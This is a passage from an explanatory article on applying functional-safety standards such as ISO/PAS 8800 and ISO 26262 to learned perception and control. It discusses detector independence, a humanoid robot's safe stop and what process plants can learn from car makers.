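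Two networks trained on similar data can have freedom from interference if they run on separate processors, but they should not count as independent merely because separate teams or companies built them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues, for software in general, that two unrelated organisations may license the same model or train on the same public data, so engineers have to measure independence on the actual pair.

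*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao, 2026) offers two measures for doing this with object detectors. One captures how much the detectors cover each other's errors, and the other how consistently they agree on correct results. Nagao used both measures in a driving simulator to choose combinations of detectors and a voting rule. The measures can help a designer find a better pair, but a simulator can't show how often both detectors would fail in conditions it doesn't reproduce.

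### Use and criticism since publication

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 outside perception, to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and the AI system around it. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 because the function has no complex sensors. In that respect, estimating battery charge resembles a process measurement more than pedestrian detection does.

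BMW's framework follows ISO/PAS 8800 to develop its networks, but Werling and colleagues find two gaps in the standard. It assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI, which is one of the hardest steps in automated driving. It also recommends the same methods at every integrity level, whereas ISO 26262 requires more at ASIL D than at ASIL A. Without such grading, developers can't easily tell how much work is enough.

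*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its users intend. The paper's other main concern is delay, since a correct answer is of little use if it arrives after the car should have braked. A car maker that buys a language model also depends on its provider for much of the evidence.

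ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. The registry lists two preliminary projects to replace it, ISO/PWI PAS 8800-1 and 8800-2, as abandoned. Judging by the numbering, ISO seems to have planned to split the document into two parts, but the entry includes no reason for dropping the projects and no successor. The 2024 edition remains the published one, and its six-year limit as a publicly available specification runs out in December 2030.

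### A robot that falls when its power is cut

Safe states are an even harder problem for walking robots. Cutting the power stops an ordinary industrial machine safely, but it makes a walking humanoid robot fall over, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Siemens with a robot that carried small cubes around a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres.

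A light curtain guarded the open side of the cell. When someone crossed it, a safety controller sent a stop signal by radio, and the robot's own balancing software had to bring the robot to a standstill. Engineers can assess the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but not the balancing software, which has no known rate of dangerous failure and runs on a computer without a safety rating. In a conventional emergency stop, two power switches stop the machine, with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour.

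The balancing software also has to determine how to stop, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over and a robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step first. The whole response takes up to about 1.1 seconds. In that time, a person walking at the safety standard's assumed speed of 1.6 metres a second covers nearly 1.8 metres, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

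Ding and colleagues interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but they rule out only failure rates above 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is not enough even for SIL 1. The team does not claim that the complete system meets SIL 3.

### What a process plant can use

Some plants, such as a reactor that must keep its cooling running, share the robot's difficulty. If a learned controller normally runs the cooling, the SIS cannot protect the reactor just by switching that controller off. The SIS needs its own way to keep the coolant moving, such as a pump with a separate power supply and conventional, safety-rated control.

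The distinction between faults and output insufficiencies would also be useful to plants. The neural flame detector's certified PFD covers only hardware failures, so a buyer could ask the manufacturer for its miss rate and the data behind it as well. The link between safety requirements and data would show whether the training images included dusty flames or a sooty lens.

Plants that combine two learned detectors should test them on the same flame losses and count the cases that both miss, because that count cannot be worked out from separate test results for each detector. Pairing a learned detector with a conventional one that uses a different physical principle is likely to work better than adding a second network.

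An ASIL does not convert to a SIL, so a network developed to ASIL B for a car has no equivalent SIL for a burner. ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from tables of severity, exposure and controllability, without calculating a PFD, and the controllability rating often depends on a driver.

Car makers also have far more data than plant operators. A large fleet can record thousands of rare situations in a year, while a plant may have a few burners that seldom lose their flames. Checking assumptions after installation would therefore be much harder at the plant, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence beforehand.

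Car makers accept learned perception in safety functions because they have no simpler way to detect pedestrians, so their experience does not justify replacing a pressure trip with a neural network.
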